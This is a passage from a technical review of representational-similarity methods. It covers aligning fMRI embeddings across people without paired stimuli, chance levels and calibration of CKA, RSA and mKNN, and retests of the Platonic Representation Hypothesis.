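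Hyperalignment has produced good evidence for the weak claim that distances agree once the pairing is known. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* used it to show that people share many directions with little variance as well as the few with the most. Agreement is limited even when the stimuli are identical, because people look at different parts of a picture. *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations* (Borovska and de Haas, 2024) found that the more two people differed in where they looked, the more their representations diverged in V1.

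In the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that known correspondences are what reveal the geometry two systems share, because they remove the effect of each system's arbitrary coordinates. The strong claim is that the geometry can be found without these correspondences.

In *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, Thual, Tran and colleagues (2022) matched places on one person's cortex to places on another's, using distances along the cortical surface and each place's responses in a large set of shared experiments. This raised the correlation between two people's activity maps from 0.258 to 0.356. The study does not test the strong claim, because the researchers knew throughout which experiment was which.

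A few groups have tried matching representations without pairing the items beforehand. Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*, tested this first on an artificial network standing in for visual cortex and then on human brains. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, aligned the similarity structures of visual areas in mice and in humans, and found common structure across individuals within the same area. In both species, they could also align different higher visual areas with each other, so a successful match is not enough to show that two recordings come from the same area.

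### Learning an embedding from repeated viewings

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, ran a stricter test on the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They fitted everything on photographs that only one person had seen, so no two people shared a training image. They then tested on 515 held-out photographs that all eight had seen three times.

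They could not match the raw responses directly. Each person's data covered about 85,000 voxels, and a single viewing of a photograph is so noisy that the closest match among that same person's responses on another viewing was the right photograph only 7 per cent of the time. So they first trained an encoder for each person, which turns a response into an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers. It has four steps:

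1. Weight each voxel by its reliability, which is the average correlation between its responses on different viewings of the same photographs. Voxels with a negative correlation get a weight of zero.
2. Compress the weighted voxels into 768 principal components.
3. Find the 128 weighted sums of those components that agree best from one viewing to the next.
4. Adjust the 128 numbers with a small neural network, trained to place viewings of the same photograph close together and viewings of different photographs far apart.

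The encoder has no access to the photographs, any model's features or anyone else's brain data. It learns only from knowing which of a person's brain responses were to the same photograph. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* explains that photographs were repeated often because the participants were doing a memory task in which they had to spot repeats. With the embeddings, the closest match within a person was the right photograph 82 per cent of the time.

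### Finding the rotation

Each person now has a cloud of thousands of points in 128 dimensions, and the clouds come from different photographs. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues looked for a rotation or reflection that aligns one person's cloud with another's. Such a map leaves every distance unchanged, so it can succeed only if the two geometries already match.

They began by grouping each person's points into clusters and computing how similar the cluster centres were to one another. Then they paired one person's centres with the other's so that the two tables of similarities agreed as well as possible. A two-dimensional example shows how this reveals the rotation. Suppose person A has centres at (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The inner product is 0 for the first and second, −3 for the first and third, and −2 for the second and third. Person B has centres at (1, −1), (0, 3) and (−2, 0), in an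 unknown order. Only one pairing reproduces A's three inner products. It matches (3, 0) to (0, 3), (0, 2) to (−2, 0), and (−1, −1) to (1, −1). A quarter turn, which sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, carries each of A's centres onto its match. The same turn predicts where B would place any other photograph, so one that A has at (2, 1) should be at (−1, 2) for B.

With real data the centres match only roughly, because the two people saw different photographs. The next step therefore gives each of A's points a stand-in partner, which is the average of the points in B whose similarities to the matched centres are most like its own. Procrustes alignment fits a first rotation to these stand-in pairs. The method then rotates A's points, takes each one's nearest neighbours in B as its new partner, fits the rotation again and moves part of the way towards the new fit:

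$$R^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left((1-\beta)\,R^{(k)} + \beta\,\hat R^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $R^{(k)}$ is the rotation after $k$ rounds, $\hat R^{(k)}$ is the new fit, $\beta$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ returns the nearest rotation or reflection.

If the first rotation is badly wrong, the nearest neighbours are too, and the refinement converges on a wrong answer. The first rotation depends on the random clustering, so Marcos-Manchón and colleagues ran the procedure ten times for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people. To choose among the ten without using labels, they checked the rotations for consistency across trios of people. Rotating from person A to B and then from B to C should give the same result as rotating directly from A to C. They picked the set of rotations that came closest to satisfying this for every trio.

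This criterion, cycle consistency, tests whether the rotations are compatible with one another, but compatible rotations can still be wrong. If the brain embeddings had a mirror symmetry like the one that made matching fail for face photographs, flipping every map into and out of one person's embedding would leave all the cycles intact, but the matches for that person would be wrong. Only the labelled test images can rule out this error.

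The chosen rotations still do not fit together exactly, so a last step, synchronisation, replaces them with one rotation per person into a common space. It looks for rotations $R_s$ such that

$$R_{s\to t} \approx R_s R_t^\top$$

for every pair of people $s$ and $t$. In two dimensions a rotation is just an angle. If the estimates are 30° from A to B, 40° from B to C and 76° from A to C, the route through B falls 6° short of the direct one. Synchronisation spreads the error evenly, which gives 32°, 42° and 74°. An error in one pair's rotation is then partly corrected by everyone else's.

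### How well the brains matched

To test the rotations, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues took one person's embedding of a test photograph, rotated it into another person's space, and ranked that person's 515 embeddings by similarity to it. The right photograph had an average rank of 2.70, compared with 258 by chance, and came first 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Synchronisation improved the mean rank to 2.11 and the share ranked first to 82 per cent. Every pair of people matched well, with mean ranks ranging from 1.04 between the first and second person to 4.56 from the second to the fifth.

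The table compares the rotations before synchronisation with other methods. "Top-1" is the share of photographs for which the right answer ranked first.

| What was compared, and how | Mean rank | Top-1 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed raw responses, no alignment | 189.28 | 0.007 | 0.39 |
| Compressed raw responses, Gromov-Wasserstein | 166.04 | 0.011 | 0.39 |
| Embeddings, Gromov-Wasserstein | 80.96 | 0.465 | 0.64 |
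| Responses mapped into a language model's space | 7.93 | 0.350 | 0.76 |
| Responses mapped into a vision model's space | 5.54 | 0.480 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings, rotation found without pairs | 2.70 | 0.780 | 0.63 |
| Embeddings, rotation fitted to known pairs | 1.68 | 0.882 | 0.63 |

The last row used up to 485 additional photographs that both people had seen. Knowing the pairs raised the top-1 score by about ten points, or six points over the synchronised result. So for these embeddings, geometry alone recovers most of what shared stimuli would provide. This is much better evidence for the strong claim than the finding that the best network matched 26 per cent of objects to human judgements.

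Gromov-Wasserstein matching did much worse on the same embeddings, partly because it used only the 515 test embeddings, without their labels, while the rotations came from thousands of training photographs per person. It ranked the right photograph first nearly half the time, but when it missed, the right photograph ranked about 150th on average, compared with about 9th for the rotations. This is an odd combination, and it may mean that the search worked for some pairs of people and failed completely for others, as can easily happen when a search has many local minima.

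Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also tested whether the shared space preserves enough information to predict one person's voxel responses from another person's embeddings. They fitted a regression from one person's embeddings to that person's responses, then applied it to someone else's aligned embeddings. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.350 on average, compared with 0.431 when the embeddings came from the same person.

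### Retrieval and RSA disagree

The language model's space scores best in the table on RSA, but it has the lowest top-1 score of the four methods that use a rotation or a model's space. For each person, a regression maps brain responses to the features that a language model computes from captions of the photographs, so both people share a reference space from the start. Their mapped responses probably have the same broad layout, with food in one region and street scenes in another, but lose the detail that separates one street scene from another. The networks that correlated with human judgements but matched almost no individual objects had a similar problem.

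A photograph can also be easy to identify when many of its distances to other photographs are inaccurate. Identification requires only that no other photograph lies closer than the correct one. For the first two people, the embedding of one viewing identified another viewing of the same photograph at least 98 per cent of the time, but the distance matrices from the two viewings correlated at only about 0.6.

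RSA also cannot show whether an alignment has worked, because rotations do not affect it. The score is 0.63 whether the rotation is found with or without known pairs, and it would be 0.63 for a random rotation too. Only retrieval shows whether a method found the agreement between the two geometries.

### What a single run achieves

Schnaus and colleagues took their October 2026 method for matching images to captions and tested it on the same brain data, using the encoders of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues. Their method also starts by pairing cluster centres, but it uses a stronger solver for this step, and the choice of solver mattered more than any other they examined. It then alternates between pairing individual points one to one and refitting the rotation. On average, 3.3 per cent of the wrong photographs lay closer than the right one, compared with 3.5 per cent for Marcos-Manchón and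 colleagues' method. The results varied too much between runs and pairs of people for this difference to mean much.

Both figures are much worse than the original mean rank of 2.70 among 515 photographs, where only about 0.3 per cent of the wrong photographs lay closer than the right one. Schnaus and colleagues used a larger test set, about 900 photographs judging by the ranks they report, so it must have included some that not everyone had seen three times. They also averaged over ten random runs, arguing that without labels nobody can tell which run was the best, whereas Marcos-Manchón and colleagues had selected among ten. Cycle consistency does offer a way to tell, but it needs at least three people, so a researcher with data from only two would have to accept whatever a single run produced.

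The people's photographs also came at random from the same collection, so the clouds had similar shapes even though no photograph appeared in both. If one person had seen mostly kitchens and another mostly wildlife, many clusters would have had no counterpart. When Schnaus and colleagues took images from one collection and captions from another, the share of wrong captions that lay closer than the right one rose from 15.4 to 23.6 per cent. They attribute most of the rise to one way of extracting features from text. Nobody has yet tried matching the brains of people who saw very different kinds of picture.

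### How much the encoder contributes

All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not determined how much of the shared geometry comes from the encoder and how much from the brain.

The encoders cannot have created the correspondences, because each learned from one person's data alone. If photographs of giraffes end up in matching places for two people, the match must come from something in both brains. But the encoders could have made the two geometries more alike than they were in the brains. Suppose one person's visual cortex responds very differently to indoor and outdoor scenes and only slightly differently to animals and vehicles, while another's does the opposite. Their responses would then differ by a stretch, which no rotation can undo. If the encoders rescaled each person's responses according to how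 well each direction repeats across viewings, the stretch could disappear, and a rotation would be enough to align them.

The distances depend heavily on training. Without the small neural network in the last step, the correlation between the distance matrices from two viewings by the same person fell from 0.53 to 0.23. But noise alone could explain the poor matches between raw responses, because those responses barely identify the same photograph even within one person.

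Results from a second encoder are somewhat reassuring. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) divided the cortex into 500 parcels, hid the data from some parcels during one viewing of a photograph, and trained a network to predict those parcels' embeddings computed from another viewing of the same photograph. They used four of the same eight people and the same alignment procedure. The correct photograph ranked first among 1,000 candidates 59 per cent of the time, and its mean rank was 7.45.

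When the network was trained to predict the hidden parcels from the same viewing, without the other additions, matching between people was close to chance. A shared design is therefore not enough to produce a match. The test is weaker than it looks, though, because that version also failed to recognise a photograph when the same person viewed it again, so it had learned little about the photographs that could be aligned.

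Jassim and colleagues also used anatomy and rescaling to help the alignment. They fitted a separate rotation for each of 66 parcels in the visual parts of the cortex, using an anatomical atlas to match parcels between brains. Before rotating, they rescaled each person's embeddings so that every direction had equal variance, then restored the other person's scaling afterwards. The complete map can therefore stretch as well as rotate. Without the rescaling, the right photograph still came first 49 per cent of the time, so most of the match does not depend on it.

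Their alignment was good enough for a captioning system trained on one person's embeddings to work unchanged on another's. On the second person, the system scored 0.453 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, compared with 0.674 on the person it was trained on and zero without the rotation.

Giving each person a different kind of encoder and then looking for the rotation would test this caveat more directly, but neither group tried it. So far, the finding is that different brains share enough structure for encoders of the same kind to produce closely matching geometries. Nobody has established the stronger claim that the brains' own responses differ only by a rotation.

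### From brains to networks

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did compare brains with networks, but they used known pairs. They fitted a map from the final layer of each of four networks to each person's embeddings, using every photograph in that person's training set. One version of the map allowed only a near-rotation, which can also drop dimensions when the network has more than the embedding. The other was ridge regression, a penalised linear fit. They tested both on the same 515 photographs.

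| Network | Near-rotation: mean rank | Top-1 | Ridge regression: mean rank | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained with labels | 13.33 | 0.29 | 8.85 | 0.41 |
| CLIP | 21.65 | 0.23 | 7.86 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 22.71 | 0.24 | 5.86 | 0.51 |
| Sentence model, given captions | 35.62 | 0.08 | 27.05 | 0.11 |

Even with thousands of known pairs and a flexible map, the best network did worse (mean rank 5.86) than another person's brain did with no known pairs (2.11). The choice of map also changed which network looked most like the brain. DINOv2 ranked third by mean rank when the map could only rotate and first when it could stretch. It evidently contains much of the information in the brain embeddings but arranges it differently, which linear predictivity alone would not have shown.

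The gap between networks and brains is hard to interpret. The comparison favoured the networks in that their responses contain no measurement noise, but it also favoured the brains, because both sides of a brain-to-brain match had passed through the same kind of encoder, while the networks' features were not encoded. That encoder cannot simply be applied to a standard image network, because it learns from differences between repeated viewings and such a network responds identically every time. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also used only the networks' final layers, although the recordings include early visual areas that may correspond better to earlier layers.

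Neither they nor Jassim and colleagues tried to match a network to a brain without pairs. The closest thing to such a test is a small experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a language model's word embeddings to magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the brain's response to words. MEG measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head. On 149 words, 49.8 per cent of the wrong answers lay closer than the right one, about what chance would give.

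The matching probably failed because the recordings and the word embeddings shared almost no geometry, not because of the search. Even with the correct pairing supplied, the CKA between them was only 0.01, compared with 0.62 between pairs of people in the fMRI data. The failure is therefore weak evidence about matching fMRI data to vision models, which agree much better. After the near-rotation, the distances from the best vision model correlated with the brain embeddings' distances at 0.41, compared with 0.63 between two people. Unpaired matching works better when the two sides share more geometry, so a network and a brain would probably match more coarsely than two brains do. Researchers would also need some known pairs to check the result, because there is still no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two geometries are similar enough to align.

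## How much similarity arises by chance

Researchers can easily score how well two geometries agree when they know which items correspond, but systems with nothing in common do not always score zero. Their scores rise when the systems have many units and researchers show them few items. Reporting only the best match among many layers raises the scores further. Larger networks have more units and more layers, so they can appear more similar to each other, or to a brain, even when their representations are no more similar.

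### Many units and few items

Suppose two systems, one with $d_x$ units and the other with $d_y$, respond to $n$ items with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The units in one system are unrelated to those in the other, but the sample covariance between any two is almost never exactly zero. Its average square is $1/(n-1)$, so with 1,024 items a typical covariance is about ±0.03.

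Linear CKA squares these covariances and adds them up, and two systems with 1,024 units each have more than a million of them. With $X$ and $Y$ centred, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove. For 1,024 items and 1,024 units on each side, it is about 1,025.

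To get a score, CKA divides by the size of the same total within each system. A system with $d$ units has $d$ variances, each close to 1, and about $d^2$ covariances between different units, each with an average square of about $1/n$. Its own total is therefore about $d+d^2/n$. If both systems have $d$ units,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

which is 0.5 when there are as many units as items. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the version for unequal numbers of units, $1/\sqrt{(1+n/d_x)(1+n/d_y)}$.

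If two systems are unrelated, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one system has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, where $n$ is the number of items. The expected mKNN score is therefore $k/(n-1)$, regardless of the number of units. The table compares the two measures for 1,024 items.

| Units in each system | Chance CKA | Chance mKNN, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
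| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

CKA behaves this way because of the diagonal of the item-by-item tables, which holds each item's inner product with itself. In a very wide, noisy system, the patterns for any two different items are nearly at right angles, so the numbers off the diagonal are small compared with those on it. This makes two such tables look alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that measured CKA also approaches 1 for two systems with a modest true similarity, as units are added and the number of items stays fixed.

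RSA leaves out the diagonals of the distance matrices it compares, and because it uses a correlation, it also ignores the average distance. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, RSA's chance level stayed near zero as the number of units increased, while that of Procrustes similarity rose.

Real layers do not spread their variance evenly over all directions, and this lowers the chance level of CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average over all ways of shuffling the items:

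$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},\qquad r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$, and $r$ is the effective dimension. Four components have an effective dimension of 4 if their variances are equal, but only 1.9 if the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1. Two layers with thousands of units but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05 over 1,024 items. In practice, width still matters. Gröger and colleagues found that, among image networks from the same family, the score needed to beat chance rose with the combined number of units, with a correlation of 0.88.

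Debiased CKA, which leaves the diagonal out of the calculation, removes this problem. Its average over shuffles is exactly zero, and with 1,024 items the values for individual shuffles typically differ from zero by about 0.001.

### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, or to which brain region, so many compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, enough that some will score well by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

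Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit that doesn't require the pairs to be independent and grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. They also simulated pairs of networks whose layers contained only noise, and the highest CKA rose steadily as the number of layers per network increased from 2 to 128. In real networks, searching for the highest score also makes the effect of width worse, because that score tends to come from layers whose chance level is already high.

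Comparisons with brains involve the same kind of search. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) compares several image networks with fMRI responses to the 515 shared photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset. One analysis takes each network's highest RSA score across all layers and time steps. A recurrent network's activity changes while the image stays on, so this search has more distinct scores to choose from than it does for a feedforward network, which responds the same way at every step. The paper's main analysis is safer because it fits the layers on photographs outside the 515.

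### Calibrating against shuffled items

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation null, which is the set of scores that remain after shuffling which item goes with which. To compare two networks, they follow these steps:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the items in the second network, using the same new order in all of its layers. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
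3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. The shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of the 501 scores (500 shuffled and one real) that are at least as high as the real score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

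All layers need the same shuffle because they are not independent. If a network had 30 identical layers, searching through them would give no advantage, because every layer would have the same score. Their scores would still be identical after a shared shuffle. If each layer had its own shuffle, each value in the null distribution would be the best of 30 separate draws. The threshold would then be too high, and a real similarity could go undetected.

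The maximum score across pairs of layers also has to be calibrated. Suppose a researcher instead calibrates each of 100 independent, unrelated pairs separately and then picks the best. About five would exceed their own 95 per cent thresholds, and the probability that at least one does is over 99 per cent. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, scores calibrated this way still rose with the number of layers. They stopped rising only when the null distribution was built by repeating the whole search.

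### Retesting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Its main evidence is that more capable language models overlap more with vision models in which items they represent as neighbours. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth raise similarity scores that aren't corrected for chance.

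Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with the same 1,024 pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 model pairs) and took the highest score over all layers. The ratio of units to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each measure, they correlated the score, before and after calibration, with the language model's capability.

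| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in mKNN barely changed, while much of the trend in CKA and Procrustes disappeared. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between language models and video models. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to each other. This is a weaker claim because two systems with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

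In the retest, all 204 pairs had a significantly higher CKA than chance, most with the smallest possible p-value, so the retest does not rule out a shared global geometry. The tendency of more capable models to agree better weakened, though the correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still well above zero. All 12 language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the retest cannot show whether either trend continues in current models.

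Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that a version of CKA that counts only very short distances showed no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. But its uncorrected scores were close to 1, which suggests that almost every item counted as similar only to itself. If so, the test had few distances to compare.

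### Comparing links without their lengths

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN uses only nearby items and ignores how far apart they are, while CKA uses all items and depends on the size of their inner products. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), argues that the retest therefore cannot show whether convergence fails at large scales or fails for exact distances. In September 2026 they tried to separate these possibilities with a measure that covers all the items but uses distances only to choose links.

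The measure relies on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through the pairs of items from closest to farthest and adds a link whenever the two items are not yet connected, directly or through others. A tree on $n$ items always has $n-1$ links. If $\mathcal T_X$ and $\mathcal T_Y$ are the sets of links in the two systems, the overlap is

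$$S=\frac{|\mathcal T_X\cap \mathcal T_Y|}{n-1}$$

Suppose two systems each place a cat near a dog and a car near a bus, with a wide gap between the animals and the vehicles. Both trees link cat to dog and car to bus, then join the two groups by the shortest link between them. If that link is dog to car in one system and cat to bus in the other, the trees share two of three links, an overlap of 0.67. With $k=1$, mKNN would be 1, because each item's nearest neighbor is in its own group. By chance, two trees share about two links whatever their size, so the chance overlap for 1,024 items is about 0.002.

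You et al. measured tree overlap for the same 204 pairs of models, using Gröger et al.'s calibration. Every pair shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with the size of both the language model and the vision model. Across the pairs, tree overlap and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the links that connect the whole set.

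They then made both measures depend on distance. For every link or neighbour that two models shared, they compared its length in each, after dividing by a typical large distance in that model. A shared link earned full credit if the two lengths $\ell_X$ and $\ell_Y$ were equal and less if they differed:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \ell_X-\log \ell_Y|}{t}\right)$$

A smaller $t$ makes the requirement stricter. The table shows how much credit a link keeps when its two lengths differ by 10 per cent, and how much of the average score remains. The last two columns show the trend, the average rank correlation between language-model size and score within a model family.

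| $t$ | Credit at 10% difference | mKNN kept | Tree overlap kept | mKNN trend | Tree trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

The scores had to fall because the weights can only reduce them. The weakening of the trends is more informative, because multiplying every score by the same factor would not change a rank correlation. Both trends weakened at a similar rate, which supports You and colleagues' view that convergence fails more for exact distances than for large scales. They found the same pattern with cosine similarities, with distances measured along the estimated surface of the data, and in comparisons of video models with language models.

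### How global the shared tree is

A month later, Shi and colleagues showed that tree overlap is less global than it seems. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, because the procedure reaches that link while the item is still unconnected. Such links make up at least half of any tree, and made up about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared in the vision-language comparisons. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$, which explains why the two scores correlated so closely.

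The remaining links, like the one from dog to car, carry information about larger scales. Shi and colleagues found good evidence that models share more of these links than chance would produce, but only weak evidence that the number grows with model size.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration should have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on the highest chance level among all pairs, even if the best score comes from a different pair. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.10, so the calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.40, but one of its other layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.30. Its calibrated score is then 0.14, so it looks less similar than the small model, even though its best pair scored higher and may have had a low chance level.

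In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop using only the layers' effective dimensions. The family has only four models, so the correlation can vary widely. But the calibrated trend remained negative when Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, and prepared the data as in the original Platonic study. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

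A researcher who searches over layers still needs to calibrate the maximum, by repeating the search under the null, to learn whether two networks share anything at all. But the calibrated score is a poor measure of how much they share when some layers have much higher chance levels than others. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the layers in advance or by using a measure with the same chance level for every layer, such as mKNN.

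Debiased CKA should also avoid the problem of unequal chance levels, since its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Yet in Gröger and colleagues' retest, its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01, a larger drop than ordinary CKA showed. Unequal chance levels cannot explain this drop, and its cause is not obvious.

The surviving trend in mKNN also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested up to a million image-caption pairs and found that mKNN between vision and language models collapses if $k$ stays fixed. The 10 nearest items are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so a fixed $k$ tests much finer similarity in the larger set. Shi and colleagues found that scores stay nearly stable if $k$ grows in proportion to the number of items. The neighbourhoods that vision and language models share are evidently fairly coarse, as the unpaired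 matching of images to captions also suggested.

### Few images and many voxels

Brain experiments usually have far fewer items than tests of networks, and often more units than items. If two people's 85,000 voxels contained only independent noise, their uncorrected CKA over 515 photographs would be about 0.99. Real voxels share much of their variance, so the chance level is lower, but it still depends on the size of the region.

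*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows how voxel counts can distort a comparison of brain regions. It compares two image networks with three people's fMRI responses to 720 photographs of objects. On average, V1 had 997 voxels and the left fusiform face area had 112. If independent noise replaced both the recordings and the activations of a 10,000-unit layer, the formula for unequal sizes would give a CKA of 0.74 for V1 and 0.35 for the face area. The layer would seem to resemble V1 about twice as closely as the face area only because V1 has more voxels.

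With the real recordings, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher when the photographs were paired correctly than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled photographs and positive for the correct ones in early visual areas. It also reproduced a pattern from earlier work, in which early brain areas match early layers best and later areas match later layers best. For MEG recordings of responses to 1,854 photographs, uncorrected CKA was the same whether or not the photographs were shuffled, and debiased CKA showed no similarity.

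Random numbers scored differently from shuffled brain recordings. Murphy and colleagues suggest this is because uncorrected CKA picks up a general structure typical of neural data. The formula of Shi and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. In that formula, the average score after shuffling depends only on the number of items and the effective dimensions of the two datasets compared. Shuffling brain recordings doesn't change their effective dimension, but random numbers have a much higher one.

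mKNN is not immune when there are few items. With 92 images and $k=10$, its chance level is 0.11 instead of 0.01. For RSA the average chance score is close to zero, but researchers still have to shuffle correctly to find out how far a single score can stray from it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, reorders the rows and columns of one table together, 10,000 times, and warns against shuffling the individual entries.

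Suppose that in both systems, one of 20 images lies far from all the others, and the other 19 are equally far from one another. If the same image is the outlier in both, the two tables correlate perfectly. Shuffling whole images makes the outliers coincide one time in 20, so even a perfect correlation has a p-value of about 0.05. Shuffling the 190 distances separately would almost never put all 19 long distances back in the right places, so the same correlation would look like much stronger evidence.

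Recording few neurons causes the opposite error. Chun and colleagues show that even debiased CKA then underestimates the true similarity, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{r_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{r_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}}$$

where $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. If both populations have an effective dimension of 100 and the researcher records 100 neurons from each, two identical geometries score about 0.5. Shuffling cannot reveal this, because it shows only what unrelated systems would score.

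Chun and colleagues confirmed the problem with recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two macaques. Standard estimates of CKA between separate groups of electrodes within one region of one animal were well below the true value, which should have been 1. With their correction, the similarity between the two animals was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. Image networks also matched IT less well than V1, but relative to the similarity between the two animals, their match was about equally good in all three areas. Without the correction, a researcher might have concluded that networks fail specifically at the later stages of vision.

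The disputes over the Platonic hypothesis bear only indirectly on brain comparisons, because network responses, unlike brain recordings, contain no measurement noise. They suggest that two systems can match in which items are neighbours, and perhaps in the order of all distances, even when the distances themselves differ. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model where two networks learn the same relations among items with different training objectives. Each network stretches the distances differently, so their CKA stays below 1 regardless of the amount of data. RSA with rank correlation is unaffected by such stretching, so it may suit comparisons between networks and brains better than CKA. However, Gröger and colleagues' correlations before and after calibration do not include RSA, so they don't show whether its trend would persist.

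### What survives shuffling

A score that beats the permutation null shows only that the pairing of items matters. With many items, even a tiny agreement can beat it. Over 1,024 items, a debiased CKA of 0.005 would be more than three standard deviations above zero but would tell us very little about how the two systems work. The test also doesn't show where the agreement comes from, so similarity caused by a confound in the stimuli passes as easily as any other.

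Shuffling also assumes that all pairings of items would be equally likely if the systems were unrelated. Grouped items violate this assumption. Suppose an experiment shows 12 photographs of each of 50 objects. Photographs of the same object produce similar responses, so the experiment has closer to 50 independent items than 600. Shuffling all 600 photographs separately breaks up the groups, which makes the null scores vary too little and chance agreement look significant.

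Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Shuffling the objects while keeping each object's 12 photographs together tests whether the two systems agree about the objects. Shuffling only the photographs within each object tests whether they agree about differences between photographs of the same object. A network and a brain region could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

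## Matches produced by the choice of stimuli

A match score higher than those obtained after shuffling the item labels shows that two systems tend to represent the same pairs of items as similar. This may be because both respond to the same feature, or because they respond to different features that vary together in the stimuli.

Suppose one system responds only to an object's shape and another only to its gloss. A researcher shows both systems two glossy balls and two matte boxes. Both group the balls together and the boxes together, one by shape and the other by gloss. Their distance matrices are identical and the RSA score is 1, although the systems share no features.

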